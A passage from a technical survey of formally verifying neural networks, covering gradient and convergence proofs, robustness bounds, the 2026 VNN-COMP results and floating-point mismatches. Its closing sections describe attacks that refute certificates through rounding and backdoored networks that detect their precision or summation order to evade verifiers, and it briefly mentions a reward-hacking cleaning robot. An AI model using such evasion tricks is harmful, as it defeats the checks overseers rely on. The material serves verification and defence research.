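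### Backpropagation

Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by going through the graph in reverse. It starts with a number at the output, called the seed, and at each node it multiplies by the slope of that node's operation. For the example graph with x = 0.6 and seed 1, the steps are:

1. The product y = h × x contributes x = 0.6 to h, and h = 0.2 to x.
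2. ReLU has slope 1 at z = 0.2, so z also gets 0.6.
3. The sum z = wx + b contributes 0.6 × w = 1.2 to x, 0.6 × x = 0.36 to w, and 0.6 to b.

The two contributions to the input x add up to 1.4. This is right because y = 2x² − x when x is above 0.5, and the slope of that curve is 4x − 1.

For a graph with several outputs, the derivative D⟦G⟧(x) is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, counting the weights as inputs. In the example it has a single row, (1.4, 0.36, 0.6). The theorem in TorchLean is that for every input x and seed s,

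backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s.

The transposed matrix maps from the output space back to the input space, so one backward pass gives the derivative of a loss with respect to every weight, however many there are.

The theorem assumes that the shapes in the graph match, that the arithmetic is over the real numbers, and that the rule for each operation agrees with that operation's true derivative. The first stage of the proof is algebraic. It shows that, for a small change δ in the inputs, carrying δ forwards through the graph and multiplying by s gives the same number as carrying s backwards and multiplying by δ. The second stage uses calculus to show that the forward rule for each operation is its derivative, then uses the chain rule to extend this to the whole graph, one node at a time.

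George and colleagues state the first stage for any kind of number that has the necessary operations, including floats. As printed, this is too broad, because the claim can fail for floats. For a graph that only multiplies by a, the claim is that (aδ)s = δ(as). If a and δ are 10³⁰ and s is 10⁻³⁰, then in 32-bit arithmetic aδ overflows and the left side is infinity, while the right side is 10³⁰. The main theorem avoids this problem because it covers only real numbers.

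### ReLU at zero

ReLU has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above zero, and no derivative at zero. In the example, z is 0 at x = 0.5. The slope of y is 0 just to the left of this point and 1 just to the right, so y has no derivative there. Backpropagation still returns 0 or 1, depending on the slope that the software uses for ReLU at zero.

The answer can be wrong even where the network as a whole has a derivative. For example,

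ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If the software uses slope 0 at zero, backpropagation at x = 0 gives 0. If it uses slope 1, the answer is 2.

TorchLean therefore has a second version of the theorem for a particular input, which also assumes that no ReLU receives exactly 0 there. Similar conditions apply to logarithms, square roots, division and maxima. An exact zero is usually improbable for an input drawn from a continuous distribution, but it can occur with ordinary inputs. For example, a blank image whose pixels are all 0 gives every ReLU in the first layer an input of 0 if the biases start at 0, as they often do.

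TorchLean's theorem requires a proved rule for every operation in the graph. George and colleagues have proved rules for linear layers, convolutions, softmax, several smooth activation functions and basic attention. The theorem does not yet apply to the gradients of some models that TorchLean can run and train, including full GPT-style networks and the masked blocks they are built from.

### Perceptrons and Hopfield networks

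Even when the gradients are correct, guaranteeing that training converges requires a theorem about the learning algorithm. Proof assistants now contain several such theorems.

The simplest result concerns the perceptron, a classifier with weights w that labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. Whenever it mislabels a training example x with correct label y, it adds yx to w. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) describes a 2017 Rocq proof by Murphy, Gray and Stewart of a bound on the number of mistakes in training if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w labels every example correctly.

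The textbook argument is short. Suppose no example is longer than R, and some vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example, with γ above 0. Each mistake raises u·w by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w was on the wrong side of the example. If w starts at zero, then after k mistakes

kγ ≤ u·w ≤ |w| ≤ R√k,

so k is at most (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples there are. But if the data contain the same input once with each label, no weights can separate them, and the perceptron makes at least one mistake on every pass for ever.

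Cipollina and colleagues' own subject is networks with feedback, which they formalise in about 16,000 lines of Lean. A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s and recalls them from damaged copies. Every pair of neurons u and v has a symmetric weight w_uv, and each neuron has a threshold θ_u. An update sets one neuron to +1 if its weighted input reaches the threshold and to −1 otherwise. The proof that this settles down uses the energy

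E = −½ Σ w_uv s_u s_v + Σ θ_u s_u,

where s_u is the state of neuron u and the first sum runs over all pairs of different neurons. An update that changes a neuron either lowers the energy, or keeps it the same and turns a −1 into a +1. The network can therefore never return to an earlier state once it has left it. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ states, so if the updates go round the neurons in a fixed order, the network is stable after at most n × 2ⁿ updates. That is 10,240 for ten neurons and about 10³² for a hundred, so for large networks the theorem guarantees an end without giving a useful time limit.

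For other update orders, the textbook version leaves out a condition. Cipollina and colleagues found that every neuron must keep being updated, a condition they call fairness. A neuron that is never updated can stay in the wrong state forever.

They also verify Hebbian learning, which stores m patterns p₁, …, p_m by setting all thresholds to zero and the weight matrix to

W = Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ − mI,

where I is the identity matrix. If the patterns are orthogonal, then Wpⱼ = (n − m)pⱼ, so each pattern is stable as long as m is less than n. Overlapping patterns add a disturbance term, which can make a stored pattern unstable.

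Stability does not guarantee reliable memory. Suppose four neurons store (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and the network starts from (1, 1, 1, −1), which differs from each pattern in one place. Under the Hebbian weights, the third and fourth neurons each take the other's value when they update. The network converges to the second pattern if the third neuron updates first and to the first pattern if the fourth does, and both outcomes are consistent with the convergence theorem.

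### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine has the same energy function but updates its neurons at random. Its neurons take the values 0 and 1, and an update sets a neuron to 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(ΔE/T)),

where ΔE is the energy with the neuron on minus the energy with it off, and T is a temperature. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Cipollina and colleagues prove detailed balance and the other conditions for convergence, so the chain approaches a single distribution, in which the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/T). They had to prove the Perron–Frobenius theorem about non-negative matrices first, because Lean had no version of it. The result includes no rate of convergence, and large machines can take very long to settle.

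For learning, they prove that the standard update follows the gradient of the log-probability of one training pattern. For the weight between neurons u and v, with a_u for the state of neuron u in the pattern, the gradient is

(a_u a_v − average of s_u s_v under the machine's own distribution) / T.

A small enough step in this direction raises the probability of the pattern unless the gradient is already zero. Repeated steps would make the machine memorise that single pattern and produce it almost all the time. Learning a distribution over many patterns, machines with hidden neurons, and convergence over many steps are left for later work.

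### Value iteration and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning deals with choosing actions for long-term reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. A discount factor λ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration finds the best policy by repeating

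v(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + λ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ. If the algorithm stops once every value changes by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible one. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) verified this algorithm and three related ones in Isabelle/HOL.

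With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0013. A process with a reward of 1 at every step has a true value of 20. Starting from 0, the algorithm stops after 131 rounds with an error of 0.024. The rule keeps this error below ε/2, and the other half of ε allows for the loss from choosing actions based on slightly wrong values.

While writing the formal proofs, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found gaps in the textbook they followed. For a variant that uses each updated value immediately, they had to change the algorithm's last step before they could prove the accuracy guarantee.

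The verified code uses exact fractions, which grow longer with every round. It solved 24 of 47 benchmark problems by value iteration, with a limit of four hours per problem. A floating-point version solved 41 but lost the guarantee. The best compromise used a fast unverified program to find the values and the verified code to run the final round, and solved 40 with the guarantee intact. This works because the stopping rule is valid for any starting values.

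CertRL, a 2021 library for Rocq, contains proofs for value iteration and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. According to Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, it considers only policies without random choices and does not include efficient verified programs.

All these algorithms start with a complete model of the world, so they plan instead of learning. Q-learning works from experience. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each state and action, and after moving from s to s′ with reward r it updates

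q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + λ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ],

where α is the step size. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy that generates the experience, a Markov chain that reaches every state without cycling, and step sizes that shrink on a set schedule.

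Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a given policy as a weighted sum of features. Here the step size falls roughly as n^(−ν), for some ν between 2/3 and 1. The weights converge to a specific limit, but they can still give inaccurate values if the features are poor.

Convergence proofs in this field are error-prone, and one reason for the project was that some published ones had turned out to be wrong. However, the theorem is far from current practice. Deep reinforcement learning violates its hypotheses by replacing the table of estimates with a neural network and by changing the policy that gathers the data as the network learns.

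### Gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights a small step against a gradient estimated from a few examples. The standard guarantee for convex losses assumes that the starting point is at distance R from the best point and that the gradient estimates have root-mean-square length at most G. With a suitable step size, the average of the first T points then has an expected loss within RG/√T of the minimum. For R = 10, G = 1 and a million steps, this bound is 0.01.

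Theorems of this type are becoming much easier to formalise. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not have completed the Q-learning project with little human help, mainly because they were poor at turning informal statements into precise ones. *ProofLoom* (September 2026) presents a system of AI agents that does this translation for stochastic optimisation without human help. Given a published algorithm, theorem and proof, the agents model the algorithm in Lean and develop any missing mathematics. One of its examples is stochastic mirror descent, a generalisation of stochastic gradient descent. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports a machine-checked convergence rate for a new accelerated gradient method, in 7,384 lines of Lean.

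Neural networks do not have convex losses, though. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might compute abx when the correct output is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct output for every x. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between them would too, but (0, 0) always outputs 0. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. This is consistent with the usual theorems for non-convex losses, which guarantee only that the gradient becomes small.

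### What the weights have learned

TorchLean's semantics defines which function a given set of weights computes, and a convergence theorem describes what an algorithm converges to if the theorem's hypotheses hold, but neither establishes that the function is good.

Suppose 100 examples each consist of 1,000 random numbers, with labels assigned by tossing a coin. These examples are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case some choice of weights fits any labels. The perceptron theorem then guarantees that training ends with every example labelled correctly. The trained classifier also has an exact semantics, since anyone can compute its answer to any input, but it is right only half the time on new examples.

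TorchLean also contains a universal approximation theorem: for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some ReLU network with one hidden layer approximates it as closely as desired. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, George and colleagues define the training objectives precisely but do not try to prove that the resulting models learn anything useful.

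In reinforcement learning, the reward can differ from what the designer wants. Value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy for the rewards in the model. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up, the optimal policy may be to drop the rubbish and pick it up again, and the proof of optimality would still be correct.

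## Proving a property for every input in a region

Once a network has an exact meaning, one can try to prove that its output satisfies an inequality at every point of a region, including points that nobody has tested. The standard example is local robustness. Take a photograph x₀ that the network assigns to the right class c, and let X be the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. It is robust on X if, for every other class j,

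f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for all x in X,

where f_c and f_j are the scores. Testing cannot establish this. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 10²¹⁴⁷ variants.

Many other properties have the same form. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one for a network that plans how to operate a power grid. For any demand within a given range, the plan must not break physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

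### Intervals and linear bounds

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two separate ReLU units, and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0, but a verifier that does not detect that the units are identical has to bound y from information about each unit separately.

Interval propagation applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. It gives each unit a range of 0 to 1 and y a range of −1 to 1. The range for y is loose because x appears twice.

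Linear bounds keep track of x. If a unit's input z can range from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so with α = 1/2

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. Swapping the lines gives y ≥ −1/2, so the range is now half as wide.

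CROWN applies this idea to deep networks. It writes the output as a linear expression in the units of the last layer, then replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is an expression a·x + b, whose largest value on X is

a·x₀ + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_n|).

Units whose input cannot change sign on X need no approximation, since they return either z or 0 throughout.

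The tightness of the bound depends on the slope α. In the example, the upper bound on y is 1/2 + |1/2 − α|, so a slope of 0 or 1 does no better than intervals. α-CROWN, the optimised form of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the search finds poor slopes, though it is looser.

### Splitting into cases

In the example, no choice of slope brings the upper bound under 1/2, but splitting the region at x = 0 does. For x from 0 to 1, both units return x, so the linear bounds give y = x − x = 0. For x from −1 to 0, both units return 0. The output is therefore exactly 0 on the whole region. The split helps interval bounds less, because they still give a range of −1 to 1 for x from 0 to 1.

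Branch and bound first bounds the output on the whole region. If the bound is too weak to prove the property, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It stops when it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample.

A split can divide the range of an input, which works well if there are only a few inputs. For images it is usually better to split on whether a unit's input z is positive. But deep in a network, the images with z ≥ 0 do not form a box, so the formula for the largest value does not apply directly. β-CROWN therefore adds a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the quantity to be bounded from above. This term cannot decrease the quantity where z ≥ 0, so an upper bound on the sum over all of X is also an upper bound on the original quantity in that part of X, and a well-chosen β makes the bound tighter.

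The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of units whose sign is uncertain, but with good bounds the search can dismiss most cases in large groups.

### Why some networks are hard

It is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a box makes a ReLU network's outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. The problem is in NP because a list of which units are on serves as short evidence for a "yes". With those units fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or show that none exists for that pattern in polynomial time.

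To see that it is as hard as any problem in NP, one can turn logical formulas into networks, as the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark does. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" can become the unit

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To rule out fractional inputs, let the second output add up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each of these terms is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 then exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A method that was fast on all such networks would be fast on every problem in NP.

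Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running that input through the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual instances are manageable. Four tools solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, which have up to 100 variables.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network and a property, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The organisers run the tools on hardware of equal cost.

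The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above and solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting and proved 544 properties.

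The 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances involve one kind of very small text classifier, and without them the winner's share is 91%. On the other hand, the designers of some image benchmarks removed instances that basic CROWN could already prove. Results for α,β-CROWN varied widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
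| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
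| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu properties has become much faster. When researchers first studied them, each property took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, 15 of them in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The regions allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A large network can be easier to verify than a small one if its region is small enough that fewer units change sign.

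The safeNLP network is a small classifier whose input is a list of 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. Each region is a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any real sentence, so the 662 counterexamples are not necessarily misleading sentences.

### The price of certified robustness

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and on which a verifier proves it robust. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to be easy to certify labels 83.5% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% with ε at 2/255 of the full brightness range. For another 6.6% of the images, α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 1,000 seconds. By comparison, the CIFAR10 network that Bazinet and colleagues studied was right about 94%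 of the time.

Ordinary and certified accuracy are both lower for larger regions. At 8/255, a change in brightness of about 3%, a network of the same design classifies 57.2% of the images correctly and is certified on 35.5%. At 2/255, widening the network raises ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowers certified accuracy to 60.3% and increases the share of undecided images to 14.3%.

The certified accuracy of 66.0% covers only 10,000 regions, one around each test image. Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the same verifier could certify the network on at least 64.8% of new images from the same distribution, provided that nobody used the test images to choose the network.

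### Wrong answers

The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one deduction. Agate had 955 of the 1,135 deductions, and its developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure how often a tool claimed to have proved a false property.

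That error is more dangerous, and it is hard to detect. If tools disagree, the organisers run the proposed counterexample through the network. But if every tool misses the counterexample, a false "proved" earns points. Some benchmarks therefore have answers known in advance. One of these, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. The winner's one incorrect result was on this benchmark.

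A tool can also give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, meaning they can be wrong even if the program works as designed, but the competition still credited the tool with 204 of them.

### Transformers

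Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input. Suppose a token attends to two others, with scores a and b that each lie between −1 and 1. The weight on the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

which is at most 0.88. Intervals treat the top and bottom of the fraction as unrelated, so they give an upper bound of e/(2e⁻¹), or about 3.7, although no attention weight can exceed 1.

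The competition's transformers classify small images using two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The regions allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each.

Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties hold, typically taking about a second. The benchmark cannot show whether this result is a breakthrough or a bug, because its designers had removed nearly all instances for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so the 123 seems the safer measure of what tools can currently prove.

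### Certificates and small checkers

Evidence that others can check would settle such cases. A solver like α,β-CROWN is a large program with GPU code, many search heuristics and, for some problems, a commercial optimiser. All of this belongs to the trusted base if the solver outputs only "proved". Producing a certificate as well would reduce the trusted base to the program that checks it.

For the example network, a certificate for y ≤ 1/2 needs little more than the slope α = 1/2. The checker confirms that the slope is between 0 and 1, computes the two lines and subtracts one from the other. If a bug made the solver supply α = 3/2, the checker would reject it, because the line 3x/2 lies above ReLU(x) at x = 1. In a large network, the checker needs only a single pass to check slopes that took the solver a long search to find. A solver bug therefore cannot make the checker accept a false property,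 although it can prevent a true one from being proved.

A branch-and-bound certificate must list every part of the region with a bound for each, and the checker must confirm that the parts cover the whole region. Certificates for hard instances can therefore be enormous.

TorchLean uses this design. George and colleagues prove in Lean that interval propagation is sound. For each operation, they show that if the input ranges contain the true values, the output range does too. The result extends to the whole graph by induction. For tighter bounds, an outside solver can supply a certificate C with ranges, linear bounds and slopes for the graph G. The aim is a theorem of the form

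check(G, Φ, C) = true implies that ⟦G⟧ has property Φ.

The checker repeats each step on the graph that defines the network's meaning, so it would also detect when a solver had analysed a slightly different network.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proved properties. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

### TorchLean's tests

George and colleagues tried their methods on 30 competition-style properties of networks that classify handwritten digits. Interval bounds proved none of them. Linear bounds in Lean proved 6, with or without optimised slopes, although the replay used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. An external α-CROWN solver proved 13, but the additional results count as checked only after TorchLean's checker replays their certificates. The remaining 17 may be true or false, because none of these runs used branch and bound, which TorchLean does not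 yet have in Lean.

A second test used a linear classifier on images of 8 by 8 pixels, with ε = 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified it as robust on 318, taking about 0.03 milliseconds for each. A linear classifier has no units to approximate. If w is the difference between the weights for the correct class and those for another class, and b is the difference between their biases, then the smallest margin on X is exactly

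w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|).

A check based on this formula would fail to certify an image only if some small change could alter the result or produce a tie. A check that bounds the two scores separately is weaker because it allows the same pixel to take different values in the two bounds.

### From a network to the system around it

Often the property that matters is about a machine controlled by a network. One approach adds a model of the machine to the network and gives the combination to a solver. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for the stability of a small drone, and two tools solved all 80 instances. But the model of the drone is a second network trained to approximate its motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation rather than to the drone's actual physics.

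*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) splits the safety proof into two parts. A solver proves a property ψ of the network alone. People use a proof assistant to prove that any controller with property ψ keeps the whole system safe.

Their main example is a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step the wind can change by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive distances from the centre line, s₀ and s₁ the sensor readings at the first two, and c the network's output, which changes the car's sideways velocity. If nothing changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, to 2p₁ − p₀. Steering and wind add to this:

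p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + change in wind.

The property ψ is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

Replacing the positions with the readings introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so

|p₂| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.

If the edges of the road are 3 units from the centre line, the car is still on the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25 from zero, so the same argument covers the following step and, by induction, every later one. The car only has to start safely, for example in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways velocity.

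The result holds for any number of steps, whereas tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a fixed number. ψ is also easy for the solver to check because it involves only two inputs. The formula c = s₀ − 2s₁ would satisfy ψ perfectly, and the network's output has to stay within 1.25 of it. After retraining, only ψ needs a new proof.

The tool Vehicle translates one statement of ψ into queries for the solver Marabou and code for a proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues completed the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The property ψ enters Isabelle as an assumption and the other three as an axiom, so the proof relies on both Marabou and Vehicle being correct. In Rocq the network is an opaque function, so proofs cannot inspect its weights. If Marabou wrongly reported that the network satisfies ψ, the theorem would still hold for every controller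 that does satisfy ψ, but the actual network would not be one of them. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also check that the network file is the one Marabou verified.

George and colleagues put the network itself into the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic networks because the proof assistant would have to handle millions of weights and thousands of operations. Certificates could narrow the gap between the two approaches. Imandra already has a verified checker for proofs from solvers such as Marabou, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect it to Vehicle.

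They also verify a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five measurements of the patient, including the current concentration of the drug. Here the concentration changes continuously, so the proof needs calculus. It takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq with the MathComp-Analysis library. A simplified calculation shows how limiting each dose can keep a patient safe indefinitely. If half the drug is left when the next dose is due, and no dose raises the concentration by more than 10 units, the concentration can never exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 units. A bound like this rules out an overdose, but it does not show that the doses are large enough to cure the infection.

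## From the proved model to the running one

Most verifiers prove properties of a function on real numbers, but the machine runs an exported, optimised and compiled program that computes with rounded numbers. The theorem remains true, but the program may compute a different function from the one the theorem describes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves holds for the real-number network, and practically sound if everything it proves holds for the deployed network.

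### Where the meaning can change

The first risk arises when developers export a trained network, often from PyTorch to ONNX, a file format that verifiers can read. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations. Suppose the program brightens dark photographs before classifying them, and the sample is bright. The exported graph then has no brightening step, so a proof about it does not cover dark photographs. Even when the export is faithful, ONNX files lack the implementation details needed to verify the code that runs, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

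Rounding comes next. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 only even numbers are available, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Addition therefore depends on order:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

With 64-bit numbers both answers are 1, and the problem reappears at 2⁵³.

Rounding can also break a property that obviously holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can. At 15 it returns 0.9375, and at about 15.00000286 it returns about 0.93749994, because the sum in the denominator is rounded up.

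Software also rewrites graphs to make them faster. Suppose one layer adds 2²⁴ and the next subtracts it. An optimiser may merge the two into a layer that does nothing. For the input 1 in single precision, the original returns 0 and the merged version returns 1.

A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up a long sum by splitting it among many threads and then adding the partial results. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the library and the number of inputs processed together. According to *TAO* (2025), it can also vary with scheduling, so the same program can give different results on the same input.

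These sums run inside GPU kernels, which are small programs for the graphics chip, unrelated to Markov kernels. Some kernels combine several operations, and some use a different algorithm. For example, the Winograd method for convolutions is faster than the usual methods but produces larger rounding errors.

### Inputs that refute a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these discrepancies into an attack. They trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a tool designed either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample. For each of 32 certified images from each dataset, they proceeded as follows:

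1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding region that came closest to a wrong label.
3. They changed that image's pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, without leaving the region, and looked for an image that the running network misclassified.

They tried this on five implementations of convolution, in 320 cases overall, and succeeded in 82. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases for the Winograd kernel and in 8 for the most resistant implementation.

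Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so this attack had no certificate to refute. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN issue a false certificate by designing the network as well as the input. CROWN merges layers that the running network computes one at a time, and they exploited this difference.

The darkened images sit deliberately at the edge of what MIPVerify can prove, so the attack does not show how often rounding breaks certificates for ordinary images. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that is itself formally verified and computes with exact fractions. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance. An image is robust within distance ε if its margin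 exceeds Lε. (Distance here is the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the largest change to a pixel.)

For three normally trained networks, Murray searched around every certified test image for another image that the 32-bit network classified differently, and found none at the standard distances. Some pairs of specially constructed inputs were counterexamples, but only at distances of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

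The result changed when Murray added a million to every unit of the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier's constants stay the same. But near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so a signal of 0.30 becomes 0.3125 when a million is added to it. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. With the same change on CIFAR-10, it refuted 370, or 7.9%.

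Rounding therefore seems unlikely to break a certificate for an ordinary image if the network was trained normally. A real-number certificate is much weaker evidence when the network comes from an untrusted source.

Rounding also affects VNN-COMP, because its organisers check counterexamples by running the network on them. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computed the output on a CPU. If the output missed its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

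### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different environments. One contains a unit that sums 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Adding them in that order gives 512, the exact answer. If 2²⁴ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. An attacker can connect this unit to a backdoor that changes the network's predictions whenever the result is 0.

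Interval arithmetic does not necessarily help. A careful implementation rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the range always contains the exact answer. But every step of this sum is exact when the terms are added from left to right, so the computed range is 512 to 512, which excludes the 0 that another order produces.

The researchers put four kinds of backdoor into a digit classifier and tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, a core component of the 2026 competition winner. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% of the time with it active.

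| What the backdoor detects | Where it became active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | At the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The easiest version became active in PyTorch on a GPU when the network processed images one at a time, but not ten at a time. The hardest version never became active, so the evidence that it could do harm is theoretical. The precision backdoor is more worrying because changing a network's precision is routine and no configuration detected it.

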